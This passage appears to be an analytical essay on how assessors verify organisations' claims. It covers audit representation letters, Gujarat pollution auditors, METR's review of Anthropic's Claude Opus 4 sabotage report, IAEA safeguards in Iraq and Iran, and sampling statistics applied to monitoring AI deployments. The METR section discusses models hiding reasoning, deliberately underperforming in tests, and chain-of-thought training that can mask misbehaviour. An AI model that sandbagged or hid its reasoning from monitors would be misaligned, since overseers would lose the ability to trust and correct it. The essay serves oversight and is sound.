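IAASA also notes that asking managers for a written statement may prompt them to consider the matter more rigorously. For example, a chief executive who has said in a meeting that there are no pending lawsuits may call the company's lawyer before confirming it in writing. A refusal or a change of wording may also alert the auditor to a problem, according to IAASA.

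The letter is still not enough evidence on its own for anything in it, and a reliable letter does not reduce the other work the auditor has to do. Similarly, in the United States, an archived PCAOB standard describes management's representations as part of the evidence but "not a substitute" for the auditor's own procedures. The obvious reason is that managers who had hidden a loan from the accounts would also sign the letter, so a signature is more useful for identifying careless managers than dishonest ones.

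Managers may say in the letter that their statements are true to the best of their knowledge and belief, if the auditor has found no evidence that the statements are wrong. With that wording, the letter is, strictly speaking, evidence of what the managers believe. The letter must cover every period in the auditor's report, including any before the present managers arrived. It must be dated as close as practicable to the date of the report, but not after it.

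An auditor who cannot resolve a conflict between a statement from management and other evidence has to reconsider management's competence and integrity, and then the reliability of its other statements and of the audit evidence in general. If management refuses to make the core statements, or the auditor doubts its integrity too much to rely on them, the auditor must disclaim an opinion, which means stating that the evidence was too incomplete to support any conclusion.

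### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An outsider's measurement reduces this dependence on the organisation's word only if the outsider took the measurement and reported it honestly. An assessor whom the organisation chooses and pays has a reason not to. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this incentive matters among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

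Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to send its regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to sample air and water. Plants outside the researchers' reform reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. The researchers concluded from such low prices that auditors often weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

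The experiment included 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010. Each of these plants had a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeats. Towards the end of that year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect it.

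Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in boiler smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors also reported 73 per cent of plants as being between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19 per cent of the repeat measurements fell in that range. Across all pollutants, Duflo and colleagues estimate that auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

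The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. It did not end them, since suspiciously many particulate readings still fell just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported compliance less often at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Pollution also fell at the plants under the new system, mostly at the dirtiest, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

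A reader of the old audit reports would have put the readings in the highest grade, because an outside expert had apparently visited the plant and taken them. Some were probably reported without any measurement. A reader could not have detected this from a single report, but someone who read a hundred might have become suspicious of how many readings fell just below the limit. The size of the problem became clear only after a second measurement by people the plant had not chosen.

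The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it does not show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurement had the largest effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus. The plants under the old system that received repeat visits were not a purely random sample. The researchers caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

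The Gujarat experiment also had no unpaid reviewers. An unpaid reviewer may still want access again next year, or may share the organisation's aims and move in the same circles. The experiment's figures do not show whether, or how much, such motives distort a report. The researchers could count false reports because somebody else could measure the particulate level of the smoke again, but nobody can take a similar second measurement of the risk that an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe.

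### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic asked it to review a report on its model Claude Opus 4. In that report, Anthropic (2025) argued that the model posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The argument relied on three claims:

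- Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

METR published the result on 28 October 2025 as its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. METR agreed that the risk was low for both Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1. It agreed with the claim about complex tasks and mostly agreed with the other two claims.

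METR had unusually good access. It read the unredacted report, a draft critique by another team inside Anthropic, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and internal evidence about how autonomously the model could work. METR writes that the redactions were relatively small and that the public version marks each of them, which it verified by comparing that version with the unredacted one. It also judged whether the redactions were justified. Most of the other evidence was Anthropic's account of its own models.

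Near the start, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions on which its assessment would depend. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption, with a brief explanation. METR had used a similar list with OpenAI when it evaluated the model GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers increased its confidence that the test results were not misleading. The assumptions put to Anthropic included these, in paraphrase:

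- Nobody had trained the model in a way meant to silently reduce a relevant dangerous ability.
- Training had not directly penalised the model for written reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests at any stage of its training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected this.
- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally.
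- Anthropic had not held back any other information that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be.

The last of these closely resembles management's statement that it has given the auditor all relevant information. Like an auditor, METR needed this because it could not discover what was missing by reading what it had received.

METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers. It could tell readers only that Anthropic had completed the checklist, so they do not know which assumptions Anthropic confirmed, qualified or declined to confirm. They have to rely on Anthropic's honesty and on METR's judgment that the answers were good enough. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, so that people who knew better could notice a false one. This is a sensible precaution if employees read the answers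 and feel free to object. Anthropic also stated that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risk, but readers have to take its word for this too.

### The interview and the follow-up questions

To check the answers for misrepresentation, METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call on its internal messaging system for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and let METR arrange private one-to-one interviews with the volunteers and other employees. METR had managed to interview one person by the time it finished the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's beliefs and Anthropic's answers.

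This was a good plan because people who have not read the official answers cannot just repeat them, and the freedom to approach employees who had not volunteered would have reduced the problem of hand-picked witnesses. But one interview is very little evidence. The interviewee still worked for Anthropic, and the interview gives some support only to the answers that person was in a position to know about. Such interviews are also better at exposing lies than shared mistakes, because an honest employee who shares a false belief will repeat it.

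At least one of Anthropic's answers does seem to have been an honest mistake. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and people or programs can check this text for signs of bad intent. During training, a program scores the model's output, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. If the score also depends on the chain of thought, training may remove the signs of misbehaviour from the text without removing the misbehaviour, which makes a clean chain of thought weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

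Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for further detail, Anthropic investigated and found that the amount might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of its report and acknowledged in the public version "some optimization pressure" that probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. METR later attributed the first answer to miscommunication inside the company. If METR had only asked Anthropic to confirm that answer again, it would probably have received the same wrong answer. The corrected answer also came from Anthropic, so it is still graded "attested".

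METR also asked about effective compute, an estimate of how much computation it would have taken to reach a model's performance with a fixed set of algorithms. If Opus 4 was only a moderate step up from earlier models on this measure, experience with those models is a reasonable guide to Opus 4. Anthropic shared its estimate and a little about the method. It later gave more details, including whether the model's final score on a programming test fitted the trend from earlier in its training. METR wrote that it was "not able to directly verify" the estimates, but it listed these figures, with some details about Opus 4.1, as the only redacted information that was material to its assessment of the claims.

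METR considered running Anthropic's monitoring programs on METR's own collection of recorded AI misbehaviour. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, it concluded that the recorded behaviour was too different from what the monitors were meant to detect. That may well have been right, but it left METR relying on the evidence Anthropic had shared about the monitors' accuracy.

### If one of the answers is wrong

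METR's conclusion depended more on some of Anthropic's answers than on others. If the effective compute estimate was wrong, METR would still have good evidence that Opus 4 struggled with long tasks, because it had measured for itself how long a software task the model could complete. A wrong answer about access would be more serious. If Anthropic had withheld a known way to get much better performance out of the model, METR's measurements would have been too low, and its agreement that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks might no longer hold.

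METR raised as a significant issue that Opus 4 could hide bad goals by not writing them down, especially after training that penalised such writing. It still judged the risk to be low, because the model's abilities were limited and experience with earlier models was reassuring. The attestation about training pressure was wrong, but the overall conclusion held because it had other support, some of which METR had measured itself. The same error would matter more with a stronger model, because limited abilities would no longer offer much protection. Anthropic wrote that substantially weakening any one of its argument's main supports could increase the risk substantially.

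If Anthropic's error about the chain of thought was an honest mistake, its answer on whistleblowing is about as credible as before, but a deliberate lie would cast doubt on the entire checklist. Financial auditors apply the same reasoning when they reconsider management's other statements after finding a false one.

METR acknowledged this problem in the Twitter thread that announced the review. It wrote that for many claims it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its current practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". The review itself omits this warning, which would have been more useful there. In the body of the review, METR agrees that the risk is very low "based on the evidence and reasoning presented in the report". The executive summary, which METR also published as a web page, ends by agreeing that the risk is low, without that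 condition. The summary does mention that Anthropic supplied non-public evidence, so the overstatement is mild, but someone who read only the summary would not learn that METR had interviewed just one employee to check the answers.

Later events showed that even a developer acting in good faith may not know the answer. The post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes a technical error that exposed the chain of thought to the scoring program in about 8 per cent of training episodes for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6, the subject of another sabotage report, which METR (2026) reviewed in March 2026. Anthropic disclosed the error itself, and according to the post its risk report did not rely much on the chain of thought. But before the discovery,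 Anthropic staff could have sincerely given a false assurance that the scoring program had no access to the reasoning.

The post also suggests two checks. One is to read exactly what the scoring program received in 100 random episodes, which would probably have caught an error affecting 8 per cent of episodes. The other is to change only the chain of thought in a sample of episodes and see whether the score changes. An outside assessor with access to the training system could do either, and could then write "we found" about the sampled episodes. Assessors without that access still have to ask the developer. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the material it received from OpenAI included updated answers to a questionnaire.

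## Checking what was declared and checking that everything was declared

METR could only ask Anthropic whether it had held anything back. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with governments. They call a declaration correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs in it. Suppose a government declares 100 kilograms of uranium at one plant, and exactly 100 kilograms are there. If another 50 kilograms sit in a warehouse that the government never mentioned, the declaration is correct but incomplete.

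An assessor tests whether a list is correct by checking its entries against the things they describe. This can't reveal anything left off the list, so to test completeness, the assessor starts from another source and works back to the list. For example, an auditor who suspects invented sales picks entries in the ledger and looks for the matching deliveries. An auditor who suspects hidden debts looks at what the company paid after the year end and checks whether the accounts include the debts behind those payments.

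Evidence that a declaration is complete therefore comes from searching places where the organisation declared nothing, from outsiders such as suppliers, and from comparing records that different people kept for different purposes. These methods are better at exposing an omission than at ruling one out, because a single undeclared building proves the declaration incomplete, while finding nothing in a hundred buildings only makes an omission less likely. How much less likely depends on how well the searchers chose the buildings.

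### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, to check that states use nuclear material peacefully. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Legally, this always included material that a state failed to declare, but until 1991 inspectors mostly checked declared material at declared sites.

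Iraq had such an agreement. Inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, counted the reactor fuel and found it all in place. After the Gulf War of 1991 the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and within months they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of U-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not been entitled to enter. One early clue was particles of enriched uranium on the clothes of foreigners whom Iraq had held hostage there.

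The earlier findings about the reactor fuel were correct, but it was a mistake to treat them as reassurance about Iraq as a whole.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can adopt on top of its comprehensive agreement. The state must then also describe its uranium mines, its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, its factories for centrifuge parts, its exports of listed equipment, and every building on its nuclear sites. These descriptions have to be consistent with each other, even though most of what they cover isn't nuclear material. If a state's factories have made parts for 5,000 centrifuges but its declared plants hold only 1,000, the state has to explain the difference.

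The Protocol also gives inspectors access to any place on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice, and lets them take samples elsewhere to resolve a question. They wipe surfaces with cloths, and a laboratory looks for tiny particles of uranium and measures their isotopes. In June 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that Iran had not credibly explained man-made uranium particles found at three undeclared sites (UN News, 2025). Such particles are strong evidence that a declaration is incomplete, but much weaker evidence of how much material there was or where it went. Inspectors can't search a whole country, so they need some reason to choose a place.

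### What the IAEA concludes about each state

Every year the IAEA publishes a Safeguards Statement with its conclusions for the previous year. The wording depends on what each state's agreements allowed inspectors to check and what they managed to check. *国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026), from Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, summarises the latest statement, for 2025, in a table, which is paraphrased below. "Diversion" means taking nuclear material out of peaceful use.

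| Agreements in force | States | Conclusion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | No sign of diversion of declared material, and no sign of undeclared material or activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 63 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | No sign of diversion; the evaluation of undeclared material continues |
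| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | No sign of diversion |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 1 | Declared material at facilities unaffected by the attacks of June 2025 remained in peaceful activities; no conclusion for some affected facilities | No sign of diversion at the unaffected facilities; inspectors could not verify the material at the others |
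| Comprehensive agreement with an old exemption for small quantities | 11 | None | See below |
| Voluntary agreement and Additional Protocol | 5 | Material under safeguards at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as the agreement allows | No sign of diversion of that material |
| Agreement for particular items | 3 | The material, facilities and other items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | No sign of diversion or misuse |

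The five states with voluntary agreements are the nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, and the three with agreements for particular items are India, Israel and Pakistan. All eight can have military programmes outside safeguards, so a conclusion about "all nuclear material" would make no sense for them.

The IAEA's widest wording is that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", which it calls the broader conclusion. Only this conclusion covers whether everything was declared. It still rests on finding no sign of anything undeclared, which is some evidence because inspectors had the means to notice such signs. In the 32 states without an Additional Protocol, inspectors may also have found no such signs, but they had fewer ways to detect them, and the IAEA limits its conclusion to declared material.

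A narrower conclusion does not imply wrongdoing. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) regretted that the IAEA again could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some previously declared material. The IAEA had found nothing in Ukraine that raised a proliferation concern.

The 11 states with the old exemption probably have little or no nuclear material. The IAEA explains that the original text of the exemption suspends both the state's duty to send an initial report on its material and the agency's right to verify it. The IAEA therefore has no declaration to check for correctness and no right to look for omissions, so it declines to draw a conclusion even though the risk may be tiny. This seems right, because the reasons for thinking these states harmless don't come from inspections.

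### Unaccounted for: Iraq in 2002 and 2003

The Security Council sent inspectors back to Iraq in November 2002. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat and former head of the IAEA, led the commission responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Iraq had admitted making chemical and biological weapons before 1991. It said it had since destroyed what was left, but it had done much of this in the summer of 1991 without inspectors present and could produce few good records.

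As an example, Blix told the Council on 27 January 2003 that Iraq had declared using up 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but that according to an Iraqi air force document, 13,000 were dropped in those years. The difference was 6,500 bombs, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix said that, without evidence to the contrary, his commission had to assume that these quantities were unaccounted for.

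The discrepancy showed that the two records could not both be right as Iraq presented them. It could have arisen because the 6,500 bombs still existed, because Iraq had destroyed them without recording it, because the air force document left out some units, or because the clerks who compiled the original figure had guessed. On 14 February Blix told the Council that nobody should jump to the conclusion that the missing weapons existed, but that he could not exclude the possibility. By then his teams had carried out more than 400 unannounced inspections at more than 300 sites and had found no large stocks.

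American and British leaders did conclude that Iraq still had the weapons. In his State of the Union address on 28 January, President Bush listed quantities of anthrax, nerve agent and other weapons that Iraq had not accounted for, and treated the lack of proof that they had been destroyed as a sign that Iraq still had them. A week later his secretary of state, Colin Powell, gave the Council what he called a conservative estimate, that Iraq then had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agent. On 18 March Tony Blair told the House of Commons that the idea that Saddam Hussein had destroyed the weapons on his own initiative was "palpably absurd".

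These inferences had some basis. Iraq had denied having an offensive biological weapons programme until 1995, and a government that has concealed one programme is more likely to be concealing another. Bush, Powell and Blair also cited intelligence, much of which turned out to be wrong. But the accounting gap itself gave little support to a figure for what Iraq possessed in 2003, because it measured how poorly Iraq had documented what it did in the 1980s.

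The invasion began two days after Blair's speech. The Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, then searched the country more freely than any UN inspector had been able to. Its main report, published in the autumn of 2004, largely confirmed the explanation that Blair had called absurd. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and that there were no credible signs of production afterwards. It also concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, though he hoped to rebuild his weapons capabilities once sanctions ended.

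The Group also learned why some records were so poor. Members of the biological programme had dumped deactivated anthrax close to one of Saddam's palaces and were too frightened to tell their own government, let alone the UN. An organisation that really destroyed something often cannot prove it, though assessors tend to assume that it can.

The Survey Group's account was incomplete too. It reported finding a small number of old chemical munitions, but the *New York Times* reporter C. J. Chivers revealed in 2014 that American troops had found roughly 5,000 in the years after the invasion. They dated from before 1991 and many were corroded, so they were not evidence of an active programme, but they show how much an unrestricted search of a whole country can miss.

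### Iran since inspectors lost access

Well before the war of 2025, the IAEA had trouble checking whether Iran had declared everything. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021 and has not updated its wider declarations or given access under the Protocol since. Inspectors could still verify declared uranium. Then Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

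The agency calls the result a loss of "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors don't normally recount everything on every visit, because seals, cameras and frequent checks give them an unbroken record, so last month's count is still good evidence today. If there is a gap in that record, an earlier count shows only what was there on the day it was made.

The IAEA limited its estimate of Iran's enriched uranium to a past date. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report of 4 June, Grossi estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms as of 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent, not far below the 90 per cent typical of weapons. According to a footnote, inspectors had verified 432.9 of those 440.9 kilograms, and the estimate also drew on Iran's own information and past operating records. Grossi wrote that the agency could not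 tell the stockpile's current size, composition or location.

The date of the estimate is easily lost when others report it. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, reported that "according to the IAEA, Iran maintains a stockpile" of 972 pounds of this uranium (the same 440.9 kilograms). That wording presents an estimate for June 2025 as a fact about February 2026, though the same article quotes the agency as unable to verify the stockpile's size.

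Satellite pictures filled only a little of the gap. They showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and activity at the bombed enrichment sites of Natanz and Fordow. The agency reported the movements but said it could not confirm their nature or purpose without access. A lorry photographed outside a tunnel could be there to remove uranium, repair the road or block the entrance.

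The Safeguards Statement for 2025 gave one state a split conclusion. The Japanese summary doesn't name the state, but the details match Iran. Between June 2025 and February 2026, Iran let inspectors into every facility unaffected by the bombing at least once, except a power plant under construction, and the IAEA drew a conclusion about the declared material in the unaffected facilities. It drew none for bombed facilities whose material it could not verify. Refusing any conclusion about Iran would have ignored good evidence, but a single reassuring conclusion about all declared material would have included the uranium that worried people most.

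The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspectors stopped work. By early June they had returned only to the Bushehr power plant. In January the agency had warned Iran that, without reports and access, it would be unable to conclude that there had been no diversion. In a report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the whereabouts of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium are also unknown.

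That sentence concerns only the material Iran had declared. The June report also says that until Iran applies the Additional Protocol, the agency cannot give "credible assurance about the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities". The two gaps need different remedies. If inspectors returned and found every declared kilogram of uranium, they could again draw conclusions about the declared material, but they would know little more about places Iran never declared. In a resolution of 10 June (IAEA, 2026), the agency's governing board therefore called for steps that would allow assurances about both the "correctness and completeness" of Iran's declarations.

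In 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The IAEA still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Declaring the plant made Iran's list of sites look more complete, but the declaration has too little detail for anyone to check.

Iran told the agency that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Even if this reason is valid, the evidence is still missing. A refusal may itself imply something, but that is a separate question.

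People have misread the evidence on Iran as showing either that its nuclear programme is peaceful or that it is building a bomb. In 2025, before Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites, its Permanent Mission in Vienna answered a critical IAEA report with the *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, which argued that the absence of any evidence of diversion "reaffirms the peaceful nature" of the programme. Inspectors were regularly checking Iran's declared uranium at the time, so the argument had some force for that uranium, but it had much less for undeclared material, the report's main subject. After inspectors lost access, the opposite mistake was to read "not able to conclude" as a polite way of saying that Iran was building a bomb. When the Iranian news site Tabnak published the November report in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*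 (2026), its introduction warned against this reading, pointing out that the report does not itself prove diversion.

### A correct list of deployments that leaves some out

Suppose the assessors in the earlier example can examine all 50 internal deployments on the AI developer's list. They find that every one is monitored and that the list gives the right name, owner and purpose for each. But the developer claims to monitor all its internal deployments, and the assessors have so far checked only the ones it listed.

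To find deployments that are not on the list, the assessors need records that a deployment creates even if nobody registers it. An agent needs a credential, such as a digital key or an account, to call the model or open the company's code, so the assessors ask for every credential that a program used to call the model in September. Of the 73 credentials, 62 belong to listed deployments, seven belong to short test programs that fall outside the agreed definition of a deployment, and four belong to agents that are missing from the list.

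Next they check the billing records. The developer charges each team for its use of the model, and three projects paid for agents in September without having a listed deployment. Two of these are among the four already found. The credential search missed the third because its engineers had borrowed the key of a listed deployment, which made its calls look legitimate. Two of the four agents found through credentials are missing from the billing records because they were running on a free research allowance. Together, the two searches have found five omissions.

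The overlap gives a rough idea of how many remain. The credential search caught two of the three omissions that billing revealed, or two-thirds. If it catches two-thirds of all omissions, and it caught four, there should be about six:

estimated omissions = (4 × 3) / 2 = 6

The overlap between the two searches suggests that there is one more deployment that nobody has found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. With numbers this small, the estimate is very uncertain, and it assumes that a deployment that escapes one search is no more likely to escape the other. But an agent that an engineer runs on an outside cloud account with a personal payment card would escape both.

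Assessors can check the declared uses against the total in the computing records. Suppose the listed deployments, the five additions, the test programs and ordinary staff use account for 97 per cent of the processor time spent running the model internally in September. The remaining 3 per cent could be badly labelled jobs or a deployment that everyone has missed. The assessors should report that time as unaccounted for, as Blix did with the bombs, and ask the developer to trace the largest jobs in it.

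The assessors examine the five omitted deployments and find monitoring on none of them. This would be expected if engineers switch monitoring on when they register a deployment, because anyone who skips registration then skips monitoring too. The perfect result on the 50 listed deployments was therefore weak evidence about the omitted ones, and the claim that the developer monitors every deployment was false when it was made.

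If the developer then turns monitoring on for the five, the assessors can write that it is in place on all 55 deployments they know of. They can add that they searched September's credential, billing and computing records for other deployments, and that 3 per cent of processor time remains unexplained. They should also say who supplied those records, since a developer that wanted to hide a deployment could remove it from its internal billing as easily as from its list. If the developer rents its computers from a cloud provider, the provider's invoices and usage reports would be harder to alter, as long as the assessors get them directly from the provider.

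## Extending a finding from the parts examined to the whole

In the original example, the assessors could reach only 40 of the 50 deployments. They drew 20 of those at random and found monitoring in place on every one. How much they can tell readers about all 50 depends on how they chose the 20 and why they did not examine the other 30. This example assumes that the developer's list of 50 is complete.

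### Three premises

An assessor who examines part of something and then writes about all of it relies on three premises:

- The sample came from the whole that the conclusion is about.
- An item's chance of selection had nothing to do with whether it complied.
- The assessor judged each item correctly.

If all three assumptions hold, the sample can differ from the whole only by chance, and probability theory gives the likely size of the difference. If any of them fails, the formulas still produce an equally precise-looking figure. Vets start from similar assumptions when they try to show that a country's cattle are free of an infection. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes those assumptions as "usually not valid".

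Election polls draw their samples from people willing to answer a pollster, not from all voters. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) discusses a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. Callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 of them, about 1.4 per cent, took part. The published margin of error of 2.8 percentage points accounts for chance in sampling from the people willing to answer, but not for differences between those people and other voters.

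A sample often stops being representative when files are missing. An auditor might draw 60 personnel files to check whether a company closed leavers' accounts on time, find that five are missing, and replace them with five others. But an office that forgot to close an account may also have forgotten to file the paperwork, so the replacements probably show fewer failures than the missing files would have. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022) therefore requires the auditor to count an item as a failure of the control if they can perform neither the planned check nor a suitable alternative. The auditor may replace an item only when the check does not apply to it, as with a properly cancelled cheque.

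A larger sample does not make the judgment of each item more accurate. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, states that an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. The pollution auditors in Gujarat reported on each plant individually, so nobody had to extend their readings from one plant to another, but many of the readings were false. In the deployment example, the premise would fail if the assessors looked only at a settings page that displayed "monitoring on" after the monitoring program had crashed.

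### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose that a share p of all items violate the rule. One random check then has a probability of 1 − p of landing on a compliant item. If the checks are independent, the chance that n of them all miss the violations is:

chance of finding no violation = (1 − p)^n

If a tenth of the items violate the rule, 20 checks will find no violations about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). A clean sample of 20 is therefore fairly weak evidence against a violation rate of 10 per cent. It is stronger evidence against a rate of 20 per cent, because 20 checks would then find no violations only about 1 per cent of the time.

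Statisticians usually set the limit at the rate that a clean sample would miss 5 per cent of the time. To find it, they solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3:

upper limit on the violation rate ≈ 3 / n

This shortcut, known as the rule of three, gives a limit of 15 per cent for 20 clean checks, 5 per cent for 60 and 1 per cent for 300. The exact limit for 20 is 13.9 per cent, so the shortcut slightly overstates the limit.

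*Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* describes a survey for African swine fever on Atauro, an island in Timor-Leste, with a target of 29 random samples from a population of 5,000 pigs. If all 29 were negative, the planners could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than a tenth of the pigs were infected. But a tenth of 5,000 is 500, so a few hundred pigs could still be infected.

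The upper limit is also easy to mistake for an estimate. Regulators expect drug companies to apply the rule of three to side effects that never appeared in their trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can suggest higher frequencies than the real ones. If 30 patients take a drug and none has a stroke, the upper limit is about 10 per cent. This means the trial was too small to rule out a rate that high, not that one patient in ten should be expected to have a stroke.

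A 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, a sample this clean would turn up at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below the limit. To calculate the probability that an organisation complies, the assessor also needs an estimate of how likely compliance was before the check. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) lists methods of this kind for animal disease, in which the user must supply the starting estimate. For a company's conduct, that estimate would often be little better than a guess, and the company and its critics would choose very different figures.

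A similar calculation works when the sample contains some violations. The 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7 if the assessor finds one violation and 6.3 if there are two. In the earlier check of June's alerts, the assessors reread 60 random transcripts and disagreed with the analysts' notes on two. Their best estimate is that about 3 per cent of the notes are wrong, but the upper limit is about 10 per cent, or roughly 300 of the 3,000 alerts.

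These formulas ignore the size of the whole, which hardly matters if the whole is large. Sixty random checks support nearly the same statement about 3,000 alerts as about three million. The size matters when the sample is a large part of the whole, because every compliant item that the assessor sets aside makes the next check more likely to hit a violation. If N items include M violations, the chance that n random checks without repeats find none of them is:

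(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × ... , with M factors in all

An assessor who does not know the size of the population can safely use the simpler formula, because it requires more checks. In one example in *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a European guide to disease surveillance, the formula that accounts for population size requires 313 samples and the simpler one requires 332.

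### Twenty clean checks and fifty deployments

For the assessors' 20 clean checks among 40 reachable deployments, N is 40 and n is 20. If four of the 40 had no monitoring, the chance of missing all four would be:

20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37 = 0.053

A fifth unmonitored deployment adds another factor, 16/36, which lowers the chance to 0.024. The assessors can therefore rule out five or more unmonitored deployments at 95 per cent confidence, but not four. All 20 deployments in the sample had monitoring, so any unmonitored ones within reach must be among the 20 that the assessors did not examine.

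The calculation does not cover the ten deployments the assessors could not reach, and anywhere from none to all of these could lack monitoring. Adding all ten to the four gives up to 14 unmonitored deployments out of 50, so the assessors can say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 36 have monitoring.

The 20 are not a sample from all 50. A careless assessor who treated them as one would correctly calculate a 0.067 chance of missing five violations and a 0.037 chance of missing six, and would therefore report at most five unmonitored deployments. That figure is barely a third of what the evidence allows.

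The next table shows the same calculation for other amounts of work and access. In every case, the assessors choose at random from the deployments they can access and find monitoring on every one they choose.

| Within reach | Examined | Most that could lack monitoring within reach | Most that could lack monitoring among all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 40 | 20 | 4 | 14 |
| 40 | 30 | 2 | 12 |
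| 40 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| 45 | 20 | 4 | 9 |
| 50 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

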